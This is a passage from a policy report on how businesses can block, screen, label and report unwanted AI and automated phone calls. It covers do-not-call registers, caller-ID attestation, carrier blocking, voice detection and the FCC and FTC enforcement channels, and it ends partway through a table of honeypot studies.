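One attempt to build a special-purpose register went badly. In February 2012 Congress ordered the FCC to create a do-not-call register for the centres that answer 911 calls, because automated calls were tying up their lines. Anyone who used an autodialer to call a listed number, except in an emergency, would face a fine of $10,000 to $100,000 each time. Under rules the FCC adopted that October, companies that used autodialers would have to identify themselves, obtain the list and update their copy at least every 31 days.

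The FCC then held the register back. Callers must be able to check a list to avoid the numbers on it, but someone posing as a telemarketer could have downloaded this one and used it to flood emergency lines with calls. Congress had set fines of up to $1 million for disclosing the numbers, but these would do little to deter an attacker abroad. In the autumn of 2021 the register still wasn't operating, and the FCC proposed giving the numbers to phone companies, which would block the calls. We found no later announcement that the register had opened.

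A restaurant has much less to lose from a downloadable do-not-call list, because its number is already on its door and website. But the list would still identify businesses that find automated calls especially disruptive, which would help anyone planning to tie up their lines and demand money to stop.

### How a register for AI calls could work

A yes-or-no lookup would avoid handing out the list. The calling service would submit the number it was about to dial and learn only whether it could go ahead. An attacker could still test numbers one by one, so the register's operator would need to know who holds each account and limit how many queries each account can make. Publishing the numbers in scrambled form wouldn't keep them secret, because a computer can scramble all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and look for matches.

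A lookup would also make the 31-day wait unnecessary, since a refusal could take effect within minutes. It would reduce privacy somewhat, because the operator would see which platform was about to call which business. That hardly matters for a tyre shop, but it might for a small-town clinic with few patients. The operator doesn't need the customer's name and could delete each query after answering it.

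Google could easily pay a fee of $23,425 a year, but somebody who has built an agent at home to book her own haircuts wouldn't pay it. Such agents usually reach the phone network through a company like Bland, which could check the register for all its customers. The law could require whichever company connects the call to check the register. Calls from a homemade agent would then be checked even if its builder had never heard of the register.

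Businesses would need separate settings for sales calls and calls from customers' agents, and perhaps a third for checks of opening hours and stock. The calling service would have to declare the type of call when it looked up the number. Some sellers would be tempted to declare a sales call as a survey, but a regulator could catch them by comparing the declaration with a recording or transcript, if the service had to keep one.

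The register must also check that whoever registers a number controls it. This matters more for blocking customers' AI agents than for blocking sales calls. If a rival puts a salon on the sales list, the salon misses some pitches and may never know, but if the rival also blocks customers' agents, the salon loses bookings. Americans can register by calling from the number, but this proves only that the caller has access to the phone, which a disgruntled employee would also have. When someone applies in bulk on an organisation's behalf, Australia's Do Not Call Register asks for more. Its *Bulk applications* page lists written authority, such as a letter from a senior officer, and a bill or similar document linking the numbers to the account holder. A sensible compromise would be to accept a call from the number for blocking sales calls but require a phone bill for blocking customers' agents.

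The United States might not need a new statute to create a register. The FCC could try to base one on Congress's 1991 instruction about artificial-voice calls to businesses. Someone would probably challenge it in court, though, and since McLaughlin the agency can't count on judges to defer to its reading of the law.

### Callers who ignore the list

Fraudsters don't check do-not-call registers, which is the usual objection to having one. The FTC says that internet calling and faked caller ID let lawbreakers make more calls at lower cost and with less risk of being found. In July 2026 the ICO fined Thermotech Wall and Loft Surveys £240,000 for making 575,000 calls to registered numbers in six months, many of them with avatar software. It fined the company's sister firm, Jacksons Marketing, £130,000 (ICO, *Two home improvement companies fined £370,000 for nuisance calls targeting vulnerable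 people*, 2026).

The British trial found a 31% reduction in live sales calls even though rogue companies were already ignoring the list, so some callers do obey it. The remaining calls also become easier to judge. Suppose a shop gets ten AI sales calls a week, six from law-abiding companies and four from fraudsters. If the shop registers and the six stop, the receptionist can treat any AI that tries to sell her something as a probable fraud and hang up.

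A register also makes it easier to prove that a call was illegal, because an investigator can compare the caller's phone records with the list. That is how about thirty complaints against Energy Prices Direct could lead to a fine for more than 700,000 calls. Without a register, the investigator has to establish that the business told the caller to stop and that the caller rang again.

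## Blocking AI calls in the network or at the switchboard

Blocking and screening work even against a fraudster who ignores do-not-call registers and keeps no do-not-call list. He still needs a phone company to carry his calls, and that company can refuse them, as can the next one along the route. If a call gets through, the business can screen it before anyone picks up.

Blocking also suits business lines better than most of the consent and do-not-call rules, which mainly protect homes and mobiles. The FCC's rules for phone companies instead apply to the traffic those companies carry. For example, the rule on calls from foreign phone companies expressly covers calls to "residential or business subscribers".

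Unwanted calls are hard for a phone company to recognise. It can see the number, the route and the pattern of calls, but it doesn't normally listen to what the caller says. An AI agent booking a restaurant table therefore looks much like a person booking one.

### How phone companies sign a call

A caller's equipment can supply a false number, which is how fraudsters make a call appear to come from a bank. Caller ID authentication lets phone companies check the number. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how the US system, STIR/SHAKEN, does this.

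Suppose a customer rings a garage. Her phone company chooses an attestation level (A, B or C) based on how much it knows about her and her right to use the number she is calling from. It records the level, the number and its own name in a small block of data, signs the block digitally, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call. The block travels with the call through any companies in between. The garage's phone company then checks the signature with a public key, and can consider the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

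The attestation level shows how much the signing company vouches for:

| Level | What the signing company vouches for | An AI call that might get this level |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | A booking call from a number that belongs to the platform |
| B | It knows its customer but hasn't verified the link to the number | A call from an agent that rents its number from a different company |
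| C | Usually only that the call entered the network through it | An AI sales call from abroad |

None of the levels shows whether the speaker is human. The system checks only whether someone has faked the number, so even an A doesn't tell the garage who is calling, as the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Summary of Caller Identification Further Notice* points out. An AI agent calling from its user's own number should get an A, just as the user should when she makes the call herself.

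The system also works only on networks that use internet technology. If part of a call's route uses older equipment, the signature may not reach the garage's phone company. Authentication may therefore do less for a shop with a traditional landline, which already gets little protection from the consent rules.

### Good attestations on bad calls

Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestation to 3,978 of the New Hampshire robocalls that imitated President Biden, even though the calls displayed a false number. It had taken its customer's word that they were entitled to use the numbers.

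Lingo wasn't an isolated case. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. Transaction Network Services, which sells call analytics, found that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave one to 57%. An A is therefore much more reliable from some carriers than from others.

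Another figure in the FCC's document, that 48% of illegal calls carry an A, is easier to misread. A fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way is entitled to use it, so his phone company can correctly give his calls an A. An A is clearly wrong only when the number is faked or invalid. The bankers' figure also includes calls with a B, which doesn't confirm the caller's right to use the number.

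Honest AI callers, by contrast, may get only a B. That is the normal level for a platform that gets its numbers from one company and places its calls through another, because the company that signs the call can't confirm who holds the number. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the three levels into its rules and to specify what a company must check before it gives an A. That would make the levels more reliable, but they still wouldn't show whether the caller is a person or a machine.

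### What phone companies block

The easiest calls to block are those that show a number nobody should be calling from, such as a bank's incoming-only line. Phone companies keep these numbers on do-not-originate lists. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2018) allowed them to block calls that appear to come from a number if its holder asks. A restaurant that uses one line only to receive bookings could ask for this. It would still get as many unwanted calls, but fraudsters would find it harder to pose as the restaurant when they ring its suppliers or diners.

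The FCC later extended the duty to block calls based on such a list to every US phone company along a call's route. According to the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), the new rules took effect on 25 March 2026, but the agency left open the start date of one paragraph, which appears to contain this duty.

Phone companies also use analytics to look for suspicious patterns, such as a number that makes thousands of very short calls and never receives any. The FCC (2020) protected companies from liability if they block unwanted calls on this basis by default, provided that customers can opt out and the analysis takes caller ID authentication into account. Analytics could well catch an AI sales campaign that calls every garage in the county, but is unlikely to catch a personal AI agent that makes one call a week from its user's phone. A platform that books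 restaurant tables for thousands of people from a few numbers might look like a telemarketer.

The most drastic measure is to cut off a whole phone company. Since 2021 the FCC has run the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public list in which phone companies describe what they do to prevent illegal calls. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) counted more than 11,000 filings in July. A US phone company may accept calls directly from another company only if that company is in the database, so removing a company from the database shuts it out of the network.

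This could be effective because a few companies seem to carry most of the illegal traffic. In calls analysed by ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls and 45 carriers for 90%. ZipDX chose which calls to analyse, so the true shares may differ, but even a few hundred companies would be few enough to investigate.

But investigations have been slow. In September 2025, the FCC notified a company called Belthrough about suspected illegal traffic. Belthrough kept transmitting robocalls that impersonated banks, internet providers and border officials, according to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). In March 2026, the FCC finally ordered the companies that took Belthrough's traffic to block it. A fraudster could have made many calls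 in those six months, then moved to another carrier.

The agency can act faster when a company ignores a traceback request, which companies must answer within 24 hours. In November 2026 the FCC cut off eight companies for this and gave all other companies two days to stop accepting calls from them, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

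It is less clear whether the companies behind AI callers belong in the database. In July the FCC said it considers dialling platforms and cloud services to be voice providers if they give users two-way calling with US numbers, and asked for comments. Under that view, a company like Bland would probably have to file a plan for preventing illegal calls. If it broke the rules, the FCC could have all its calls blocked, including its users' lawful booking calls.

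### When a phone company blocks the wrong call

Blocking can also stop a business's own legitimate calls. If a restaurant rings forty diners on a Friday morning to confirm their tables, analytics might wrongly flag it as a robocaller. The rules therefore require a phone company that blocks calls to have a way to reverse mistakes quickly.

A caller can contest a block only if she knows that her call was blocked and who blocked it. The 2025 order requires phone companies to return the signal 603+ when they block a call on the basis of analytics. Cloud Communications Alliance's *The FCC requires blocking notification using SIP code 603* explains that the signal is meant to tell callers and their phone companies where to complain. A calling platform can log these codes and contest the blocks, but a diner whose call fails will probably just ring another restaurant.

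Joe Bowser, a lawyer who represents calling platforms, complains in Readymode's *FCC Proposes Major Rule Changes to TCPA & Carriers’ Call Labeling* that the analytics are opaque and vary from carrier to carrier. Readymode sells dialling software, so neither is a neutral party. But a restaurant receiving calls has the same complaint. It may never find out which calls its phone company stopped, and the redress rules focus on the caller, so it depends on diners to report the problem.

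Some callers are also more likely than others to be blocked by mistake. Convo provides video relay, in which an interpreter speaks on the phone for a deaf person who is signing. It told the FCC that its users' calls might get a C and that phone companies could then block them or mark them as spam. A restaurant that asked its phone company to reject every call with a C might unknowingly turn these customers away.

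### Names, customer checks and Chinese carriers

Since October 2025 the FCC has made several proposals to strengthen this system, but few of them have become rules.

The FCC's October 2025 proposal covers call branding. A phone company that tells a consumer that a call has an A rating for caller ID would also have to show the caller's verified name. Mintz's *FCC Proposes New Rules for Call Branding and Caller ID Verification* (2025) explains that phone companies could send the name using Rich Call Data, a standard that can also carry a logo and the purpose of the call. In May 2026 the FCC still described this as a proposal, and we found no final rule since.

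A receptionist who saw "Google" on the display could decide whether to answer. But the proposal is about what consumers see on their handsets, and many shops have phones that show only a number or nothing. Branding would also depend on accurate A attestations, and Transaction Network Services told the FCC that it must fix those first.

The other main proposal would make phone companies check their customers more carefully. They already have to know their customers and take effective measures against illegal calls, but they can choose how. On 30 April 2026 the FCC proposed requiring them to collect and verify details such as a new customer's name and physical address before providing service, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026). They would have to keep the records for four years after the customer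 left and check again if something looked suspicious. The base penalty for breaking the rules would be $2,500 per call, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive KYC obligations for originating providers* (2026).

A penalty of that size might change how phone companies behave. Numeracle, which sells caller-verification services, told the FCC that carriers have a conflict of interest because they earn money from the volume of calls. The rules would mainly help businesses that get AI calls indirectly, by making it easier for investigators to find out who was behind a number. On 23 July the rules were still a proposal, and we found no final version.

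In May the FCC had also proposed requiring phone companies to check each other more strictly. A company would have to collect and verify information about any company that sends it calls, review that company's compliance with the rules, monitor its traffic, and cut it off if it was a likely source of illegal calls. The FCC argued that this was more practical than equally strict checks on customers, because its database listed about 11,000 phone companies, while there were 471 million retail phone connections.

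On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The decision also restricts internet phone providers that use equipment from companies such as Huawei and ZTE, according to KFBK News Radio's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026), and the agency is considering whether to revoke existing authorisations. The decision may hinder some fraudsters abroad, though they may still be able to rent US numbers through somebody else, and it won't affect a booking call from Gemini or Muse.

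### Blocking numbers at the switchboard

Most AI calls that annoy a restaurant are probably legal, or at least not obviously illegal, so its phone company has little reason to block them and the restaurant has to do it itself.

A restaurant can start by blocking the numbers a platform is known to use. This works reasonably well for Google's automated calls, which come from designated numbers. Unlike an opt-out, a block doesn't depend on Google to record and honour the request, and it would still work if calls were turned back on, as they were for about 200 locations in 2019. But a number block is less selective than Google's settings. If Google uses the same numbers for bookings and for checking opening hours, the restaurant loses both kinds of call. Somebody also has to update the list if Google adds a number.

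Blocking is harder with a company like Bland. If the restaurant blocks a number that several Bland users share, it could also block a supplier's delivery updates. It can't know a paying user's own number in advance, so it has to answer at least one call to discover each number.

### Making the caller answer a question

A business can have software answer calls first instead of relying on callers' numbers. Pandit, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype*, built a smartphone app called RobocallGuard that does this. Calls from the user's contacts ring as usual, and the app rejects numbers on a blocklist. It answers all other calls without ringing the phone and asks callers to name the person they want to reach.

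If the caller gives the right name, the phone rings and displays a transcript of the exchange. If not, the app asks again and checks how the caller reacts, because a person usually stops to listen while a recorded message keeps playing. The app then labels the call as a robocall or an unwanted call from a person, hangs up, and saves the recording so the user can ring back if the app was wrong.

The researchers tested the app on 8,000 real robocalls collected by a phone honeypot, a set of numbers that exist only to attract unwanted calls. The app detected all of them. The researchers also found in a user study that it preserved the normal phone call experience for callers and recipients.

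The result is impressive for recordings but is weak evidence about AI callers in 2026. Pandit and colleagues recognised the problem and used Google's Duplex as their example. They expected their app to mistake such a caller for a human, but to stop it anyway as long as it didn't have the user's name. That defence fails for a business, because an AI agent that has looked up a restaurant on a map has its name, as does every other caller. The app also runs only on smartphones, so it can't screen calls to a shop's landline.

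A different question might work for some businesses. A wholesaler that deals only with regular customers could ask for an account number, which a stranger's sales software wouldn't have. A restaurant has no equivalent because it wants strangers to call.

A phone menu is a cheaper option. "Press one for bookings" stops a recording that can't press keys, but not Call for Me, which navigates menus for its users. Google has mapped some menus in advance. The restaurant could also use the menu to sort callers, with a line such as "If you are an automated assistant, press nine". Pressing nine could lead to an AI receptionist, or to a message that the restaurant accepts bookings from software only before five o'clock. This wouldn't stop a dishonest seller, whose software would press one. Gemini already introduces itself as an AI, so it would have little reason to hide this from a menu, but we found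 no test of whether it or any other agent follows such an instruction.

### Detecting a synthetic voice

Software that recognised generated speech would also catch sellers who lie about using AI. It could analyse the first few seconds of a call and estimate whether the voice is generated.

We found no recent published study that measures how well detectors recognize synthetic voices on calls to ordinary businesses. Results from clean studio recordings would be a poor substitute. A phone line removes part of the sound and compresses the rest, which may remove some of the small irregularities a detector relies on. People also call restaurants from cars and busy streets. A detector trained on last year's synthetic voices may do worse on this year's.

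Even a good detector can wrongly flag a surprising number of calls when most callers are human. For example, a restaurant might get 200 calls a week, 10 of them from AI. If its detector catches 95% of the AI calls and wrongly flags 2% of the 190 human calls, it will flag an average of 9.5 AI calls and 3.8 human calls a week. So nearly 4 of the roughly 13 flagged calls would come from human customers.

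The proportion depends heavily on how common AI calls are. With the same detector and the same 200 calls, the averages are:

| AI calls per 200 | AI calls flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged calls that are people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 29% |
| 100 | 95 | 2.0 | 2% |

If a shop rarely gets AI calls, most of the calls it hangs up on would therefore be from people. The detector becomes more useful as AI calls become more common, even if its accuracy stays the same.

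Whether 29% is tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged calls. Few restaurants would accept the losses from hanging up on all of them. If each AI call would have taken three minutes, hanging up saves the restaurant about 28 minutes of staff time a week, but it loses nearly four human callers, some of whom wanted a table. If half of the AI calls were bookings for real customers, it loses about five of those bookings as well.

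It makes more sense to use the detector to warn employees than to block calls. The call still rings, but the display shows "possibly automated", and the employee can ask whether the caller is an AI. A wrong flag then wastes a few seconds and perhaps slightly offends a customer. The restaurant could also use the menu line instead. If it takes five seconds, the 190 human callers spend a total of about 16 minutes a week listening to it, and the restaurant doesn't hang up on any of them by mistake.

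A detector can also correctly identify a synthetic voice but misclassify the human caller as an AI. Someone who can't speak, for example, may call the restaurant, type what she wants to say and have a device read it aloud.

### Calls from the customer's own number

Call for Me gets past most of these methods. As Keverenge notes, it uses the phone owner's own number. The number is genuine, so her phone company can properly give the call an A-level attestation. She also makes too few calls for analytics to detect a suspicious pattern, and her carrier is reputable.

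Suppose a customer's AI agent calls a salon from her number every few weeks to move her appointment, and the salon gets tired of the calls and blocks the number. The customer then can't get through when she is running late. She may hear only that the call failed and could conclude that the salon has closed or banned her, so the salon could lose a regular customer.

Blocking one customer's number also doesn't stop AI calls from the salon's other customers. If thirty of them use Call for Me, the salon would have to block the numbers of thirty paying customers. By contrast, a single list of Google's designated numbers covers every customer whose AI calls come from those numbers.

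The salon's best option here is for an employee to ask the agent to put the customer on the line, since Call for Me lets the phone's owner take over at any point. If the customer has put her phone down and isn't following the call, the employee can hang up without blocking the number. This still takes up an employee's time, which blocking was supposed to prevent.

### A label for AI calls

The salon's problem would be easier to solve if each call carried a machine-readable marker showing whether the caller was an AI. The salon could then treat AI and human calls from the same number differently.

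We found no standard for such a marker. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on caller ID. The IETF's *Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (stir) Internet Drafts* listed six drafts in June 2026. They cover topics such as whether a phone company's certificate is still valid and how to send signatures when part of the network can't carry them. None would mark a call as placed by AI. We didn't check other bodies that write telephone standards, such as ATIS and 3GPP.

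The group's charter seems to leave room for one, since it covers information about callers beyond their numbers. Rich Call Data can already carry the purpose of a call, so a platform could perhaps write "AI assistant, booking for a customer" there. A receptionist could read that on a suitable display, but a switchboard would have trouble sorting calls if every platform used its own wording. An agreed code would let the switchboard sort them.

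The calling platform would set the code, or the customer's phone would if she used Call for Me. Her phone company would sign the code together with the number, and the salon's phone company would check the signature and pass the code to the switchboard. The salon could then send AI calls to an AI receptionist on Saturdays and let them ring on quiet weekdays. When the customer made the call herself from the same number, it would have no code and would go straight through. Unlike a spoken introduction, the code would arrive before anyone had to pick up.

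The FCC has already proposed something similar for calls from abroad. According to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025), phone companies would have to identify these calls, pass that information along the whole route, and send an indicator to the consumer's handset. The company that brings a call into the United States knows it came from abroad, but phone companies usually can't tell whether software is speaking unless the platform tells them.

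An AI label would therefore depend on callers labelling their own calls, and platforms would have a reason not to. If restaurants sent labelled calls to voicemail, a platform that labelled its calls would complete fewer bookings than a rival that didn't. So labelling would probably have to be compulsory to be much use. Fraudsters would still leave the label off, but a recording of an AI voice on an unlabelled call would then be evidence of a violation, even if the call was only to book a table.

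The rule should also define an AI call as one in which software decides what to say. If the label applied to every synthetic voice, a switchboard that diverted AI calls would also divert a caller who types her words for a synthetic voice to speak.

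## Where a report goes and what it achieves

A recording of an unlawful AI call does nothing while it sits on a restaurant's phone system. Someone with the power to act has to receive it and be able to work out who placed the call. A business in the United States has six main options:

| Channel | Who reads the report | What they can do | Does the business hear back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC complaint forms | FTC staff and other law enforcement agencies | Sue callers and companies that help them | The FTC doesn't resolve individual complaints |
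| FCC consumer form | The FCC's consumer bureau | Pass the complaint to enforcement staff | The FCC doesn't resolve individual complaints about unwanted calls |
| FCC portal for companies | The FCC's Enforcement Bureau | Investigate, fine the caller, share the report | The rules promise no reply |
| State attorney general | The attorney general's staff | Warn or sue the caller | Depends on the state |
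| Calling platform | The platform's staff | Stop the calls, suspend the user | Depends on the platform |
| Private lawsuit | A judge | Award damages, order the caller to stop | Yes |

Only a lawsuit guarantees the business an answer. Reporting through the other channels can still be worthwhile, but it mostly provides evidence for someone else's investigation.

### What the FTC and FCC do with complaints

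The FTC has separate forms for unwanted sales calls and for fraud. A shop that gets a call from a fake supplier should use the fraud form, because the sales call form serves the National Do Not Call Registry, which doesn't protect business lines. Investigators search the complaints for patterns, but few complaints lead to a case. The FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* counts 173 do-not-call lawsuits since 2003, or about eight a year.

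A complaint can have a quicker effect through call-blocking software. Since August 2017, the FTC has published a daily list of the numbers people complain about, with the date, time and topic of each call. Several blocking companies told the agency that the list helps them identify abusive callers.

That benefit seems modest, though. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) compared FTC complaints with calls to two honeypots, which are banks of unused phone numbers. Blocking every number in the complaints would have stopped at most 21% of the calls to one honeypot and 12% to the other. These figures assume that somebody complained before the call arrived, but the complaints usually came later.

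Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for what their users say, can also hinder FTC cases against the companies that carry or place calls. In March 2024 a federal judge relied on it to dismiss the FTC's case against an internet phone provider. An AI calling platform might try the same defence, but its argument would be weaker because its own software generates the words.

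The FCC's consumer form is the right one for an individual, presumably including a self-employed plumber. The agency received 906,622 informal robocall complaints from 2020 to 2024, about 500 a day, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*. Its consumer bureau uses them to spot trends and shape policy, and forwards complaints to the Enforcement Bureau, which may use them in a case.

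### The FCC's portal for companies

Companies have their own portal, the Private Entity Robocall Portal, for reporting unlawful robocalls and faked caller ID to the FCC's Enforcement Bureau. The FCC opened it after Congress told the agency, in the TRACED Act of 2019, to make such reporting easier for private entities.

A private entity is anything other than an individual or a public body, so a restaurant that operates as a company can use the portal. A county hospital can't, but public bodies often contact the Enforcement Bureau directly. If the plumber fills in the wrong form, the Enforcement Bureau forwards her complaint to the consumer bureau.

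The 2021 order in the Federal Register lists the details the FCC wants: the company's name and contact information, the caller ID displayed, the numbers called, the dates and times, the company's phone provider, and a description of the calls. The portal accepts incomplete reports, though the FCC warns that missing details make a case harder to investigate.

The portal suits some AI calls much better than others. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Private entity submissions of robocall violations* (2021) covers calls that break the consent and multi-line rules. Its companion rule, *Private entity submissions of spoofing violations* (2021), covers unlawfully misleading caller ID. Neither covers the duty to identify the caller, which is the main protection for a shop's ordinary landline.

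Suppose an AI voice calls a bakery's landline every morning, shows a genuine number and won't name the company it is selling for. This may well be a violation, but not one the FCC built the portal to handle. The portal does cover calls in which the same voice rings the baker's mobile without consent or fakes the bank's number to steal money. For the landline call, the bakery could still describe the missing identification and ask the Bureau to consider it, or complain to its state attorney general.

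The company can report a call if it has reason to believe the call was illegal; it doesn't need proof. The FCC treats the reports as confidential but may share them with other federal agencies, state attorneys general and the group that traces calls. SAFE Credit Union asked the FCC to publish the steps and criteria it would use to evaluate reports, but the agency refused, to protect its investigative methods. A business that hears nothing therefore can't tell whether the FCC has rejected its report or is building a case.

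Twilio, whose service lets software make phone calls, suggested a single reporting system for companies, consumers and whistleblowers. The FCC kept two forms, because consumers already knew theirs and Congress had asked for something specifically for private entities. That makes sense for the FCC, but a busy owner has to work out which form to use.

### Attorneys general, platforms and courts

A state attorney general may be a better choice when the caller is pestering businesses throughout one state, especially one like Minnesota, whose law protects business landlines. Some attorneys general forward the complaint to the company and ask it to respond. This can work with a known platform, but not with an anonymous caller.

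Attorneys general can also jointly pressure phone companies. A coalition of 51 of them sent warning letters to 37 providers that were ignoring federal rules, according to NTD's *FCC Disconnects 1,200 Voice Service Providers in Robocall Crackdown*. Complaints from several states about the same provider might prompt such a campaign, though one business's complaint probably wouldn't.

For a lawful but annoying booking call, it makes more sense to complain to the calling platform first. Google, for example, has a web form for problems with its automated calls. The platform can look up which user asked for the call and stop further calls without proof that anyone broke the law. If there is no form, the business can write to the platform's legal department, give its phone number and ask for the calls to stop.

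Writing to the platform also creates evidence. If the business later sues under the TCPA, a platform that received a dated refusal will have trouble claiming it didn't know it was breaking the rules, and may owe triple damages.

A lawsuit is mainly useful for calls to mobiles and the other lines where the caller needs consent. If an AI sales caller rings a builder's mobile 12 times without her consent, she can claim $6,000, or up to $18,000 if the judge triples the damages. She can sue in a state court, perhaps a small claims court. The TCPA doesn't require the caller to pay her legal fees, so hiring a lawyer over a single call, for $500 in damages, makes little sense.

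The builder also has to find the caller. She can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to let her subpoena phone companies for their customer's identity, but this is hard without a lawyer. If the caller turns out to be a company abroad, she may win a judgment that she can't collect.

### How investigators trace a call

A regulator has a faster method. Suppose an AI voice phones a garage at 10:14 on a Tuesday, poses as its parts supplier and gives new bank details. The number on the display is false, so looking it up won't help. But each phone company that carried the call has a record of which company passed it on, as Prasad and colleagues explain. Traceback follows those records backwards:

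1. The garage's phone company finds the call by its time and the two numbers, then names the company that handed it over.
2. The investigator asks that company the same question about the same call.
3. The questions continue along the route until they reach a company that took the call directly from its own customer, or one that brought it into the United States from abroad.
4. If the call began with a US company's customer, that company can identify the customer.

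The Industry Traceback Group does most of the industry's call tracing. Bercu (2025), its executive director, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that USTelecom, a trade association for phone and broadband companies, has led the group for ten years. The FCC has designated the group as the official traceback consortium every year since Congress created that role.

The garage can't demand a traceback itself. According to the FCC (2025), a phone company only has to answer traceback requests from the FCC, law enforcement or the official consortium, so the garage's report has to give one of them a reason to investigate. The FCC encourages companies to use the consortium's resources but doesn't require them to contact the consortium before using the portal.

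If four companies handled the call and each took the full 24 hours allowed for a reply, the traceback would take four days. A caller ID signature identifies the company that signed the call, so it can shorten the traceback if it is still attached when the call arrives.

Identifying an AI caller may take another step after the traceback, because the phone company's customer may be a calling platform with thousands of users. The platform then has to check which user requested the call. If it let people sign up with a false name and a prepaid card, the investigator may still not know who was responsible.

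### How many tracebacks, and what follows

The Industry Traceback Group traced more than 300 calls a month in 2024, according to Prasad and colleagues, and a single traceback could still take several days. If that rate hasn't changed much, there was roughly one traceback for every 440 robocall complaints the FTC received in fiscal year 2025.

The group looks for suspected illegal traffic and relies on outside sources for examples, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. Because it doesn't choose calls at random, one traceback can affect many calls. About half of its tracebacks ended abroad in 2020, and the share has since fallen. This doesn't prove that a smaller share of all illegal calls comes from abroad, because the group selects which calls to trace. That selection also makes it unlikely to trace an AI agent that only called to book a restaurant table.

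The best evidence on what happens after a report comes from the FTC's Project Point of No Entry, which targets companies that bring illegal calls into the United States. Prasad and colleagues examined 31 of its enforcement actions, which used 1,353 traced calls. Those 31 actions alone covered 5.5% of the calls that the researchers could group into campaigns at one of their honeypots (sets of phone lines used to collect unwanted calls).

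About 99% of the targeted campaigns stopped afterwards. That figure may overstate the effect, because the researchers define a campaign as a set of calls that play the same audio message. If a fraudster recorded a new script and kept calling, the old campaign would still count as stopped. Many campaigns would presumably have ended anyway. Some survived by using several phone companies. The most resilient, which threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes, used ten.

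The delay is a bigger problem. Of the 101 targeted campaigns that also reached the honeypot, 96 appeared there an average of 387 days before the first traced call in the FTC's records. A garage that reports a fake supplier can't count on anyone stopping him within a year.

The FCC has also been removing phone companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database. Its largest round of removals began in December 2024, when it ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings, NTD reports. By the time of the FTC's report, the FCC had removed more than 1,300. The removals may have stopped many bad calls, but they were for paperwork that broke the rules, so they don't show how often a complaint about a particular call succeeds.

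Official figures arrive late. Commsrisk, a telecoms website, criticised the FCC for waiting until 23 December 2025 to publish its robocall report on 2024. The FCC asked for traceback data on 2025 by 1 May 2026, and its next report to Congress will presumably appear around the end of this year.

Claims about the overall effect vary widely. USTelecom says in *Illegal Robocalls and Call-Based Fraud* that scam robocalls have fallen more than 80% from their peak. Prasad and colleagues estimated that robocalls of all kinds had fallen by 25% to 50% by 2024, and didn't credit any single cause. Calls then rose again, and in *Robocalls*, Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) cite an average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month to Americans in 2025, the highest since 2019. Scam calls could still have fallen while sales calls and reminders grew, but USTelecom runs the traceback group, so its figure needs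 independent support.

### What a business under attack can learn from hospitals

Reports from businesses have led to enforcement before. A medical paging company, which sends urgent messages to hospital staff, told the FCC that robocalls with faked caller IDs were bombarding its lines. According to the Federal Register, the company became a key source in two enforcement actions. In one, the FCC fined the telemarketer Adrian Abramovich $120 million in 2018.

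The company's report was valuable because many calls reached lines that one organisation controlled, so an investigator could compare them and look for a common source. A household that received one of the same calls would have had much less evidence to offer.

In the TRACED Act, Congress also ordered the FCC to set up the Hospital Robocall Protection Group. Its members included hospitals, phone companies, consumer advocates and government officials. Congress wanted the group to recommend how phone companies can protect hospitals from robocalls, how hospitals can protect themselves, and how federal and state governments can help. The group issued its recommendations in December 2020, and they are voluntary for hospitals and phone companies.

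A clinic or hotel can divide the work in a similar way. Before an attack, it should find out how to reach its phone company's security staff outside office hours and decide which line has to stay open. When an attack starts, it should call the phone company first, because a regulator can't clear the lines the same day. One employee can then collect examples of the unwanted calls while the others deal with real callers.

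A few well-documented calls will usually be more useful to the phone company than a total. If a clinic gets 600 calls in an hour, it can report the total to show how serious the problem is, but the phone company can use the exact times and numbers of just five calls to try to trace them. Once the lines are working again, the clinic can send the full log to the FCC, and to the police if someone demanded money.

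An attack that uses AI speech is harder to recognise than hundreds of identical recordings, because forty callers who each ask a different question about appointments could be patients. A receptionist who hangs up on them may be refusing someone who needs a doctor. The clinic therefore also needs to record what the callers said and whether they left a name or number that staff could check.

### What honeypots add to complaints

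Honeypots record every call to their numbers, so they don't depend on people deciding to complain. Only about a tenth of the numbers that called one of the honeypots in the 2024 study also appeared in FTC complaints during the same period, and the complaints included millions of numbers that the honeypot did not record.

The main academic studies come from North Carolina State University. The first, *Who's Calling?* by Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues, monitored up to 66,606 unused lines. *Diving into Robocall Content with SnorCall*, by Prasad, Dunlap and colleagues (2023), then analysed what the callers said. The 2024 study followed, and Altwlkany and colleagues later extended the method to other countries.

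| Study | Size and duration | Calls | A finding useful to businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
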